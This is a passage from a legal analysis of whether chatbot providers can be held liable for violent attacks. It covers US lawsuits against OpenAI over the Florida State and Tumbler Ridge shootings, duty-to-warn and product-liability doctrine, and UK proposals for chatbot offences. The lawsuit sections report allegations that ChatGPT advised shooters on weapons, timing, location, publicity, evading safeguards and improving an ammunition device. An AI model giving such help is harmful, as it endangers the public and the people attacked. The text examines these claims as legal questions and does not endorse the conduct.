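A provider's position changes if monitoring flags a conversation and an employee reads it. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* suggests that *Taamneh* may have less effect on banks, because they know more about their customers than social networks know about their users. A provider that has reviewed weeks of a man's messages about an attack is more like a bank in this respect. If it keeps answering his questions about weapons, it can no longer say that its relationship with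 him is the same as with any other user. If it closes his account but does not call the police, a plaintiff has to find a duty to warn in some source other than *Taamneh*.

#### Causation

The Buffalo ruling will probably be the most useful precedent for defendants in chatbot suits, because the majority's reasoning on causation does not depend on who wrote the words. A provider can argue that its user, like Gendron, made a free and extraordinary decision to kill.

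The plaintiffs would answer that the conversation made the violence foreseeable. The attacker in the running example announces his plan, whereas the recommendations Gendron received did not show that he in particular was about to kill people. An attack is hardly an extraordinary consequence of helping someone who has said he will carry one out. This argument is much stronger if an employee saw the messages, because a company's computers can hold a plan without anyone there foreseeing the attack. Gendron, for example, wrote down much of his planning on a private Discord server.

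Foreseeability also does not prove that the chatbot made a difference. Halligan's observation about provocative content applies as much to a chatbot's praise as to a racist video. The plaintiff has a better case if the chatbot gave practical help, because the chat log may record a connection to the attack that no plaintiff in the recommender cases could show.

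## Civil suits against chatbot makers after attacks

Survivors of the Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge shootings, and relatives of people killed in them, are suing OpenAI under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as carelessness and selling dangerous products. Their claims concern replies that OpenAI's own software generated, so Section 230 is less of an obstacle than it was in the suits over recommender systems. By early December 2026, no judge appeared to have decided whether their main claims could go ahead.

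### The Florida State University suits

In May 2026, Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI and Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the murders, in a federal court in Florida. Her husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of the two people killed. Dallas Express' *If ChatGPT were a person it would be facing charges for murder* lists her claims as wrongful death, gross negligence, product liability and failure to warn. She wants damages and additional safeguards for ChatGPT. Reese Gourley, a survivor, filed a separate suit in August.

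Martin reports in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* that, according to state authorities, ChatGPT told the gunman what would bring an attack more media attention, in addition to its alleged advice on weapons, timing and location.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss one of the suits. According to Law360, the company argues that it could not have foreseen the shooting and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented it. Joshi has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct.

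### The Tumbler Ridge suits

The litigation over the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada is much larger. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, counts 41 suits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is hearing them in federal court in San Francisco.

The families of seven victims sued in April. People who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed 30 more complaints on 2 September, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it had left mediation (CP24's *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). The province sued on 21 September, and the local school district is also a plaintiff. British Columbia wants compensation for costs such as mental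 health care and a replacement school. It also wants an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

The April plaintiffs allege negligence, product liability and breaches of California's business code, Global News reports. They also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting.

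OpenAI first tried to have the cases heard in Canada, arguing in September that they concern British Columbia's police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The individual plaintiffs replied in November that nearly everyone who reviewed the shooter's account was in California, and that some families might recover little more than funeral costs under British Columbia's wrongful death law. Their point about the reviewers is stronger, because the Supreme Court held in *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981) that less favourable foreign law should normally carry little weight unless the foreign remedy amounts to no remedy at all. The Court also gave less deference to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court, so OpenAI has a real chance of winning this motion.

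On 18 November, OpenAI asked Corley to dismiss all 41 suits on broader grounds. It argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots just as it protects books and video games, and that neither the company nor Altman had a duty to warn the police. A less redacted version of the motion became public on 7 December.

#### The order on the chat records

In her most important reported ruling so far, on 3 December, Corley rejected OpenAI's three reasons for keeping the shooter's conversations sealed: the Canadian police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US statute that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. Neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and OpenAI had not shown that the US statute applied to ChatGPT or prevented the company from consenting to disclosure. The Canadian Press reports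 that she called a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the media had already published much of the material.

She allowed the plaintiffs to black out guidance on making weapons and references to living third parties. The order covers the amended complaints and the plaintiffs' briefs on whether the cases belong in Canada. The complete chat logs remain subject to a further, narrower request, according to Bot Mutiny. One of the complaints, which is 90 pages long, alleges that ChatGPT wrote violent stories for the shooter, according to Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter*.

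The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI did anything wrong. But according to Corley, a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems, so she does not see the litigation as only about a failure to call the police.

### What each claim needs

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | Florida State evidence | Tumbler Ridge evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
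| Failure to warn the police | A duty to report, and that a report would have prevented the attack | No publicly known staff review before the attack | Staff reviewed the account in June 2025 and OpenAI banned it |
| Defective or negligent design | A design fault that contributed to the attack | Alleged advice on timing, location and weapons | Alleged advice on evading safeguards and on an ammunition device |
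| Aiding and abetting | Knowledge of the wrong and substantial help with it | Not among Joshi's reported claims | Staff knew of the banned account, but the shooter later used another |

In product liability, "failure to warn" means not telling users about a product's dangers, but in the Tumbler Ridge cases it mainly means not telling the police about a dangerous user. A label saying that ChatGPT might help someone plan a shooting would not have helped the victims.

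### A therapist's duty to warn

American courts generally do not require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The campus police briefly detained the patient, nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that if a therapist determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

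Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school in Tumbler Ridge, relies on this duty. He argued in October that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including the shooter. According to McIntyre, OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. The lack of a licence is a good reason not to apply the state's statute on therapists' liability, but it does not fully answer Stacey's argument. The duty in *Tarasoff* came from the therapist's relationship with the patient, not from a licence.

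Stacey's comparison is more convincing for OpenAI's staff than for its software. The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account believed there was a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. That resembles a therapist's conclusion that a patient is dangerous. OpenAI says it decided the threat did not meet its threshold for notifying the police. A jury could find that threshold unreasonable, but only if the company owed the victims a duty.

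The lack of a named target is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in the neighbourhood. He killed a five-year-old boy within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. Press accounts of the conversations OpenAI flagged in June 2025 describe gun violence scenarios but mention no particular school or person. The plaintiffs could answer that the court in *Thompson* was worried about requiring warnings about every released offender, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had singled out this user.

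The plaintiffs also allege a motive for OpenAI's silence. According to Global News, they argue that reporting this user would have set a precedent, forcing the company to create a dedicated team to report others and revealing how often it identified users as dangerous. If true, this would hurt OpenAI with a jury. But the number of such users also helps the company argue against a duty to report. Many people write about violence without intending any, and a broad duty could send police to the homes of novelists and troubled teenagers. If the duty arose only when staff had read a conversation, companies would also have an incentive to read fewer conversations.

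The Florida plaintiffs have less support for their claims. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court refused to follow *Tarasoff* even in a suit against a psychiatrist, although later legislation changed some of the rules for mental health professionals. OpenAI also says it did not know what the Florida shooter was planning.

### When the chatbot itself adds to the danger

The plaintiffs do not need to show a special relationship if OpenAI's own conduct created the danger. The California Supreme Court explained in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that people who create a risk owe the ordinary duty of care, while those who merely fail to prevent harm by others usually owe a duty only if they have a special relationship with the victim or the person who caused the harm. A duty is therefore easier to establish for a claim that ChatGPT helped to plan an attack than for a claim that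 OpenAI failed to report one.

*Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) is a helpful precedent for the plaintiffs. A Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another driver off the road, and that driver died. The California Supreme Court rejected the station's First Amendment defence and held it liable, although the teenagers had chosen to speed.

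OpenAI can rely on *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981), a suit over a sexual assault that allegedly copied a scene in a television film. A California appeals court held that the First Amendment barred the claim unless the film had incited the attack. But ChatGPT responds to events as they happen, as the radio station did, and its replies are meant for a particular person. The First Amendment defence therefore seems weaker against a claim about personal advice on an attack than against a claim about violent stories. However, the radio station encouraged listeners to race, whereas a chatbot may only have answered questions.

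Florida courts ask a similar question about duty. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), the state's Supreme Court held that a duty arises when someone's conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk". Joshi said in a statement that OpenAI knew this would happen because "it's happened before". Such general knowledge might be enough to establish a duty under *McCain*, but the court would look more closely at the facts of the particular injury when deciding causation.

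### The shooter's own choice

OpenAI says it should not be liable for what its users do. A deliberate crime can break the chain of causation in civil cases, but courts often make an exception if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves the front door broken cannot escape a tenant's claim simply by blaming the burglar. On this reasoning, a provider that carelessly helps a user plan a shooting cannot avoid liability just because the user chose to shoot.

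The defence is stronger if nothing in the conversations suggested an attack. New York's highest court rejected the claims over the Buffalo shooting partly because it considered the attack too extraordinary a consequence of the platforms' design. That ruling does not bind courts in California or Florida. OpenAI had also already identified the Tumbler Ridge attacker as a possible danger through its monitoring.

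The plaintiffs must also show that OpenAI's conduct made a difference. British Columbia says that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province will need evidence of what the RCMP, Canada's national police force, could lawfully have done in June 2025, such as interviewing the shooter or removing any guns. It will also need evidence that those steps would still have protected the school the following February.

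The design claims have a different weakness. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says that the shooter complained about newer versions of ChatGPT, wrote that she would use another AI model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. If so, she may have done much of any later planning elsewhere. The drop does not rebut the claim that OpenAI should have called the police months earlier, or show whether the remaining conversations produced anything useful to an attack. The Canadian Press cites a *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer and later advised her on improving it.

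Even a successful negligence claim may bring the plaintiffs less money than they hope for. If California law applies, a negligent defendant pays only its own share of damages for losses such as grief, and a jury could assign most of the responsibility to the shooter.

### Is ChatGPT a product?

Under California's strict product liability rules, a plaintiff does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and injured bystanders can sue as well as customers. These rules would help victims of an attack, but OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT provides a service or information and is not a product.

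In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, but suggested that product liability might apply to software that fails to produce the result it was designed for. Both parts of the decision are relevant to ChatGPT because it is software, but the alleged danger comes from the words it produces.

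In the suit over Sewell Setzer's suicide, Judge Anne Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Missing age checks and the ability to open a new account after a ban are clearly features of the app. A failure to refuse a request for attack advice is harder to classify, because the refusal system is part of the design but the harm comes from the answer. The better view is that a claim about this failure concerns the design, because OpenAI builds and tests the refusal system to prevent dangerous answers, and a plaintiff can complain that it failed without objecting to any idea.

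Even if ChatGPT is a product, a court must still decide whether it was defective. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a California plaintiff can prove a defect by showing that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect. Alternatively, if the plaintiff proves that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must show that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. To show that a safer design was possible, the plaintiffs could cite tests in which other chatbots refused more requests. OpenAI would point to its 1,800 refusals and to the value of a chatbot that can discuss violence with historians and crime writers.

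### What OpenAI's staff knew

To prove aiding and abetting under California law, the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI actually knew about the wrong and gave substantial assistance or encouragement. A suspicion that somebody might misuse ChatGPT is not enough. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California appeals court said that ordinary banking services can count as substantial assistance if the bank knows it is helping a customer commit a specific wrong. The same reasoning could apply to ordinary chatbot replies.

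A company does not gain the necessary knowledge just because its software processes a conversation. An automated flag does not prove that anyone at the company understood the danger, although it may support a negligence claim if the company ignored it. A review by employees is much better evidence of knowledge. Under California's rules on agents, a company generally has notice of what its employees learn in their work and ought to pass on. The plaintiffs therefore do not have to show that a senior manager knew, whereas British prosecutors would have to under section 250.

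Timing is a serious problem for the aiding and abetting claim. OpenAI closed the shooter's account after the employees learned about her in June 2025, but she opened another and continued to use ChatGPT. If OpenAI did not know that the new account was hers, it may not have knowingly helped her. The plaintiffs need evidence that the company connected the two accounts or that staff reviewed the later conversations. Relying instead on its failure to call the police would be a weak argument, because silence does not normally count as assistance unless there was a duty to speak.

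A stalking case shows what better evidence could look like. According to Edelson's *Artificial Intelligence*, the plaintiff in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI* alleges that the company's systems deactivated her former boyfriend's account for content about mass-casualty weapons, but that a human reviewer restored it. Edelson, a law firm that also represents Tumbler Ridge families, says the man used ChatGPT to harass her. If a reviewer deliberately restored an account after understanding that its user was planning an attack, the company would have known of the danger before the chatbot gave any further help. But a reviewer who sees alarming material about weapons in an account does not necessarily know that its owner is stalking a particular woman.

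British Columbia alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled staff who wanted to contact the police. The company can be liable based on what junior staff knew, but its leaders' involvement could affect whether it owes punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. California allows them only in serious cases, and against a company only if someone such as an officer or managing agent was sufficiently involved. Altman's personal liability would also depend largely on what he did, because a chief executive is not automatically liable for a company's negligence.

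### Laws against blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. It took effect on 1 January 2026. A provider sued over a chatbot that encouraged an attack could not defend itself by claiming that the chatbot acted autonomously.

AB 316 gives victims limited help because it does not create a new right to sue and still lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. The statute allows OpenAI's two main arguments, that the shooter chose to kill and that the company had no duty to report her. Corley might also decide that Canadian law governs the claims, or that the statute does not apply to events in 2025.

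Under a narrower Utah law from 2024, a company accused of breaking certain consumer protection statutes cannot argue in its defense that generative AI made the unlawful statement or committed the unlawful act. The law does not cover ordinary wrongful death claims.

### Why the plaintiffs do not rely on terrorism law

Victims can sue for negligence or product liability whatever their attacker's politics or their own nationality. The Anti-Terrorism Act is much narrower. It covers only international terrorism, which excludes the Florida attack because it took place entirely within the United States. The Tumbler Ridge attack took place abroad, but it mostly harmed Canadians, who cannot sue under the Act. A claim for aiding and abetting would also require that a foreign group listed by the US as a terrorist organization was behind the attack.

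Florida's own terrorism statute, section 772.13, allows people injured by terrorism to sue for triple damages. It can cover attacks within the state, but a claim under it is more complicated than an ordinary negligence claim, because the plaintiff would have to show that the shooting met the state's definition of terrorism and that OpenAI was legally responsible for the attack or for a crime that furthered it.

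In variant 1 of the running example, the attacker has no connection to any foreign group, so the Anti-Terrorism Act does not apply. Suppose instead that Islamic State plans an attack in Paris, and a member who used the provider's chatbot to prepare kills an American. The victim's heirs could sue the provider for aiding and abetting, but under *Taamneh* they would have to show that the provider consciously and culpably took part, for example because a manager had read the plan and let the chatbot continue to help.

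In *Crosby v. Twitter* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected claims over the Pulse nightclub shooting in Orlando because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that Islamic State committed, planned or authorised the attack. The gunman admired Islamic State but was not a member, and the group's praise for the attack was not enough.

In variant 3, the supporter of a banned group releases his own model because he wants it to help attackers. His knowledge is easier to prove, but the victims must still show that a group on the US list committed, planned or authorised the attack. If the attacker simply found the model online, the victims' claim would probably fail for the same reason as the claim in *Crosby*.

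The victims could argue that releasing the model was an act of international terrorism. But in *Linde v. Arab Bank* (2018), another appeals court held that giving material support to a terrorist group does not automatically count as such an act, which must be violent or dangerous to human life. A model built to teach bomb-making would come closer to meeting that test than one that only writes propaganda. Even if the victims won, the supporter might have no money to pay them.

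### What the judges could settle

If Judge Corley sends the Tumbler Ridge cases to British Columbia, she will not have decided whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty. If she refuses to dismiss them, the plaintiffs will still have to prove their allegations, because a judge normally assumes allegations are true when deciding whether to dismiss a case. The plaintiffs could then demand internal messages and question the employees who reviewed the account. Prosecutors might also be interested in that evidence, especially if it showed that someone knowingly let ChatGPT help with an attack.

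If a court rules that OpenAI had no duty to call the police, legislators could still create one, and the claims about ChatGPT's design might still survive. A broad ruling that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations would matter more for terrorism law, because it could also limit new offences for companies whose chatbots recklessly encourage attacks.

If the plaintiffs win on negligence or product liability, the result will show that a provider can owe compensation for an attack it never wanted, but not that it committed a terrorism offence. A verdict for aiding and abetting would be more relevant to terrorism liability, because courts use similar common-law principles under the Anti-Terrorism Act. A federal prosecutor would still have to prove the intention or knowledge that the criminal statutes require.

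Other courts could find a decision by Corley or the Florida judge persuasive but would not have to follow it. Even a federal appeals court could not settle questions of state tort law, because the California and Florida supreme courts could later disagree with it.

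## Proposals to make developers and providers liable

Existing law is weakest against developers who build chatbots to radicalise people but do not clearly want a killing, and against companies that are careless about what their general-purpose chatbots tell users. As Independent Reviewer, Jonathan Hall suggested a new offence to cover the developers. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords who campaigns on children's safety online, persuaded the Lords to vote for new offences that would have covered both groups. Other proposals would make companies report dangerous users or compensate victims.

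### Hall's tool offence

Hall became more cautious. In a January 2024 newspaper article, he argued that new laws would be needed if people kept training terrorist chatbots, and that in the worst cases the law should reach the big technology platforms. In his report on 2023, he left out the makers of general-purpose models. He knew of no chatbot designed to radicalise people and saw little evidence of an existing problem that needed new laws. But he thought Parliament might benefit from acting early, because the internet has revealed many isolated people, some of them children, who could be vulnerable to such a chatbot.

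A tool offence would not require the prosecution to link the developer to any user. Hall's model is section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament designed for hacking tools. A person commits that offence if he:

- makes, adapts, supplies or offers to supply a program, intending that someone use it for hacking or a related crime
- supplies or offers to supply one, believing that someone is likely to use it that way
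- obtains one, intending to use it for such a crime or to pass it on for that purpose

The maximum sentence is two years. Someone who writes a hacking program can be guilty before sharing it, whereas under the Serious Crime Act 2007 they must first do something capable of encouraging or assisting another person's crime.

Hall rejects the most direct way of adapting section 3A to chatbots, which would punish anyone who made, supplied, possessed or even accessed a generative AI model, intending it to produce statements that encourage terrorism or support a banned group. This could catch a satirist experimenting with a bin Laden chatbot, because the statements would count whatever their likely effect. It could also catch the makers of general-purpose models, since courts can treat a virtually certain result as intended. The part of section 3A that requires only belief would put them at no less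 risk, because a company with millions of users may well believe that someone is likely to misuse its chatbot. Prosecutors already face this problem with security software, and Crown Prosecution Service guidance tells them to consider whether a suspected hacking tool has widespread legitimate uses.

Hall seems to find a narrower version more acceptable. It would apply only if the program was designed to generate terrorist statements and the defendant knew this and intended or believed that people would use it for that purpose, so ordinary developers would not be liable. But Hall foresees "immense difficulties" in proving that someone designed a chatbot to produce the small part of extremist propaganda that terrorism law criminalises. A developer could say that he wanted it to explain jihadists' grievances, not to call for attacks.

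#### The hatred-based version

Hall therefore prefers an offence of making or supplying a program specifically designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexuality. He thinks this would probably cover most terrorist propaganda without labelling the developer a terrorist. The pattern of threats supports him. According to *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall, 2026), the terrorist threat in Great Britain is roughly 75% Islamist and 25% extreme right-wing, and propaganda of both kinds is often hostile to racial or religious groups.

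However, the hatred version may not be much easier to prove. Under the Public Order Act 1986, the offence of stirring up racial hatred covers threatening, abusive or insulting words. For hatred based on religion or sexual orientation, the words must be threatening and the speaker must intend to stir up hatred. If the new offence used the same definitions, the prosecution would often still have to show that the developer had a narrow class of statements in mind.

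It would also miss terrorism aimed at other targets. A chatbot designed to persuade people to kill politicians over a policy, destroy phone masts or murder police officers in Northern Ireland need not stir up any of these kinds of hatred. Parliament could cover such chatbots by making it an offence to build a program designed to encourage serious violence, whatever the motive. This offence would address the harm more directly than one based on hatred, and prosecutors would not have to show that the program's output met the legal definition of terrorism.

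Hall sees no need for a tool offence covering practical instructions, because existing law applies to developers who intend to help attackers. But he suggests the offence could extend to programs designed to get hateful material past platforms' automatic moderation.

#### Reforming the Serious Crime Act

Hall also makes a strong case for repealing the encouraging or assisting offences and re-enacting them with simpler wording, which would help in every area of criminal law.

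His more contentious suggestion is to revisit the offence that requires only belief. It covers assisting support for banned groups but not assisting the encouragement of terrorism. Parliament could remove this inconsistency by including all the publication offences, which would increase the risk of liability for companies that know from their own data that users sometimes produce propaganda, or by excluding them all, which would reduce that risk. Neither change would help with a closed conversation, where there is no publication offence to assist.

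#### The government's response

In December 2025, Mahmood, the Home Secretary, agreed to include Hall's recommendation in the Home Office's work on AI legislation and to keep discussing the options with him. She also wanted the legislation to support the growth of Britain's AI industry. The government does not appear to have published a draft offence since.

Hall's report on 2024, published in April 2026, gives reasons for both action and restraint. He wrote that "slow law lags behind fast tech" and planned to make digital technology the theme of his final annual report. But he also warned that offences created for exceptional threats can spread to ordinary crime. Ministers had already adapted the offence of possessing information useful to terrorists for a bill on organised immigration crime. His final report had apparently not come out by early December 2026, and any further advice will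 come from his successor, Rupert Jones.

### Baroness Kidron's chatbot offences

Kidron was concerned with chatbots already on the market. According to Parallel Parliament, she told the Lords that the police do not recognise a chatbot as a person, so they have no perpetrator to pursue when a chatbot causes harm. She cited the Center for Countering Digital Hate's tests as evidence that popular chatbots would help plan attacks in Britain as readily as in the United States.

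Her amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill would have made it an offence to create, supply or make available a chatbot that:

- produced language promoting terrorist offences or real-world violence, or suggested tactics or targets for them
- produced content that threatened national security or encouraged activity threatening public safety
- had not been through a risk assessment for such content

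A provider would also have committed an offence if it identified the risk of such content and took no steps to reduce it before releasing the chatbot. The maximum sentence was five years. A separate offence covered chatbots that produced any illegal content or various kinds of content harmful to children.

The terrorism offence would have avoided the main difficulties with existing publication offences. It only required the chatbot to produce the words, so it would have applied even if just one user saw them in a closed conversation. The amendment also did not state any mental element. English courts normally presume that a serious offence requires one, but the defences suggest that Kidron wanted strict liability, meaning liability without a guilty mind. Her supporter Lord Clement-Jones called the offences "strict", according to Parallel Parliament.

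The full text, in the House of Lords' list of motions and amendments of 15 April 2026, would have given defendants a defence if they proved that they had taken reasonable steps, including a written risk assessment, and had given users an accessible way to report dangerous content. Another defence covered people testing a chatbot for compliance. Directors and managers would have been guilty only if they consented to the company's offence or connived at it.

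#### How the proposal failed

The Lords passed the amendments by 203 votes to 148 on 18 March 2026, but MPs rejected them on 14 April. They were among the 532 amendments that peers made to the bill, of which the government had opposed only 27, according to the House of Commons Library (2026). In place of the rejected amendments, the Commons proposed requiring ministers to report by 31 December 2026 on their progress towards regulating chatbots under the Online Safety Act. Kidron called this "process not action", according to Parallel Parliament.

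On 16 April, Kidron asked the Lords to insist on her amendments and lost by 121 votes to 115, according to Parliament's official record. Conservative absences probably decided the result. More than 120 Conservatives had voted in a division less than half an hour earlier, but only about 45 voted on the chatbot amendments, all of them in support of Kidron.

The vote on 16 April ended the proposal for an offence of developing or supplying chatbots that generate prohibited content. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* wrongly says that the Act created this offence. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) still treated it as a proposal on 11 June, six weeks after the bill had become law without it. The new AI offences that became law concern generators of intimate images and child sexual abuse material, as Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026) explains.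 Chatbots are due to come under the rules on illegal content, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026).

#### Whether it would have worked

According to Parallel Parliament, the minister, Lord Hanson, argued that Kidron's proposed offences would leave companies unsure how to comply, could catch people acting in good faith and would not apply overseas. His first objection is fair, because language "promoting real world violence" could include a speech in favour of sending troops to defend an ally, or a villain's lines in a play. One clause on companion chatbots even seems to require language suggesting that the user's relationship with the chatbot should exclude other relationships, which is the opposite of what Kidron wanted.

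His argument about good faith is weaker, because the defence protected companies that took reasonable steps. But companies would have had to prove that they had taken those steps, and tests suggest that almost every popular chatbot sometimes produces the prohibited content. Most providers would therefore have depended on the defence from the day the offence came into force.

Hanson was largely right about overseas companies. The amendments did not expressly cover conduct abroad, although a court might have decided that a company supplying a chatbot to British users was acting partly in Britain. Kidron's package would also have let Ofcom ask a court to disrupt a chatbot's business in the UK, but only if the chatbot's provider already ran a service covered by the Online Safety Act. That condition would have excluded many of the one-to-one chatbots that the Act does not cover.

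Kidron also proposed a right to seek a court order against a provider, but only for people who had suffered, or were about to suffer, serious harm from content that a chatbot made available to them. This would have covered a vulnerable user but not a politician whom that user planned to attack.

### The image-generator offence as a model

While the government opposed Kidron's offences, it created its own in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which makes it a crime to make or adapt a program or service for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply one. The section will not take effect until ministers appoint a date for it.

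Under this offence, the prosecution need not prove that anyone created a particular image, or that the defendant wanted anyone to. A person accused of possessing or supplying a generator has a defence if he proves that he did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. A provider that hosts users' files is protected if it did not know about the generator and removes it promptly on finding out. The offence does not cover general-purpose models unless someone has made or adapted them for this use.

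| Design | What the defendant does | Mental element | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3A, Computer Misuse Act (in force) | Makes, supplies or obtains a hacking tool | Intention that someone use it for crime; for supply, belief that this is likely is enough | 2 years |
| Hall's narrower terrorism version | Makes or supplies a program designed to produce terrorist statements | Knowledge of the design, and intention or belief that people will use it that way | Not specified |
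| Hall's hatred version | Makes or supplies a program designed to stir up hatred | Not specified | Not specified |
| Kidron's terrorism offence (rejected) | Supplies a chatbot that produces terrorist or violent content, or that nobody has risk assessed | None stated; defence of reasonable steps | 5 years |
| Image-generator offence (enacted) | Makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a generator of child sexual abuse images | None stated; defence of ignorance for possession and supply | 5 years |

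Parliament could copy this offence for chatbots, but it would suit a program that writes attack manuals much better than one that writes terrorist propaganda. An indecent image of a child is illegal to possess almost regardless of context, so a court can usually recognise an illegal image generator from what it produces. Possessing a call for terrorist attacks is not generally a crime, and whether publishing it is an offence depends on the audience and the circumstances. Hall thinks existing law already covers a program specially adapted to write manuals, so a new offence would mainly remove doubt about whether a model can count as information useful to terrorists.

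### Arguments over new criminal liability

Hall suggests testing any proposal with a checklist from David Goddard, a New Zealand judge, who recommends imagining that a new law has failed and asking why. The offence Hall proposes might have little effect, because few people seem to build the chatbots it describes. Kidron's proposed offence might have been too broad, because it covered nearly all chatbots.

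The two proposals differ most in how clearly they are needed. Tech Against Terrorism's tests found only one extremist chatbot in use, so Hall's offence does not look urgent. The same tests, and the lawsuits against OpenAI, provide much more evidence about general-purpose chatbots, which he would leave out. Hall replies that legislators reacted slowly to the internet and should not repeat the mistake. Because altering a model is cheap, that is a reasonable argument for drafting an offence now, but a weaker one for bringing it into force.

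Critics also object that a developer is too remote from any attack. Hall notes that people produce a great deal of harmful content online but that little terrorism results from it. A tool offence would avoid this objection because it punishes the defendant for what he designed, as the law on hacking tools does. Kidron's offence would need a different justification, perhaps one drawn from health and safety law. British employers can be convicted for exposing the public to a risk even if nobody is hurt, unless they prove that they did everything reasonably practicable. Society accepts this for factories because the danger is physical and the employer controls it. A provider has similar control over its chatbot, but the danger depends on what a user decides to do.

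Freedom of expression is a stronger objection to Kidron's offence than to Hall's. A company facing prosecution over violent content might make its chatbot refuse to discuss war, crime fiction or the history of terrorism. Hall points out that generative AI helps people with poor literacy to deal with officials and translates information they could not otherwise read. He accepts that machine-written text may have less intrinsic value than human expression, but readers would still lose something if chatbots withheld it. Hall's offence, which depends on what a program is designed to do, would not affect most of these uses.

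Hall's main reason for keeping the hatred version outside terrorism law is fair labelling, the principle that the name of an offence should match the wrong. He wants to reserve terrorism offences for people who need special risk management. But the separation would be incomplete, because the court would still have to consider whether there was a terrorist connection if the maximum sentence exceeded two years. Such a finding can bring up to 30 years of notification requirements, as Mahmood explains in reply to Hall. A judge would at least decide this on the facts of each case, so a developer who stirred up hatred without any link to terrorism could avoid the terrorism label.

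It is less clear how much it should matter that many developers live abroad. British police will seldom arrest an engineer in California, but companies with offices, staff or customers in Britain have reasons to obey its criminal law. Hall thinks legislation could also send a powerful signal to technology companies. The government's preference for regulation is sound for foreign companies, because Ofcom can ask a court to cut off their British business. Regulation would not work against an anonymous developer who has no business to lose, though a criminal offence may not reach him either. The image-generator offence is similarly limited, because it covers conduct abroad mainly by British people and companies.

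Hall worries that the threat of a terrorism conviction could drive programmers out of the UK. A narrow tool offence should deter few of them, because hardly anyone would unintentionally design a chatbot to spread hatred. Kidron's offence would have imposed real costs, but large companies already test their models and could have handled the paperwork. A student who released a small chatbot as a hobby would have been in more danger of prosecution, because failing to assess the risk would itself have been a crime.

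### A duty to report dangerous users

None of these offences would have required OpenAI to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Hall lists suspicious activity reporting among the alternatives to criminal liability, and British banks already have to make such reports. Under section 21A of the Terrorism Act 2000, staff in the regulated financial sector can go to prison for up to five years if they fail to report someone whom they suspect, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, of financing terrorism.

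Banks' experience also shows the risk of over-reporting. Staff who risk prison for staying silent tend to report anything doubtful, and the National Crime Agency receives more than 800,000 suspicious activity reports a year, most of them about money laundering. Chatbot providers could file far more. If 100 of a provider's 100 million users were planning attacks, and its software detected 90% of them but wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others, it would flag 90 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, or more than 1,000 innocent people for each attacker.

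A workable duty would therefore begin when a trained employee has read the conversation, not when software flags it. The threshold would need to be lower than imminence, because OpenAI did not report the Tumbler Ridge attacker on the ground that the threat was not imminent. The duty should also cover all serious violence, because a moderator often cannot tell whether a user has a political cause, and a duty limited to terrorism might have covered neither Tumbler Ridge nor Florida State. To stop companies from avoiding the duty by reviewing fewer conversations, regulators could require them to have enough reviewers for the most serious flags.

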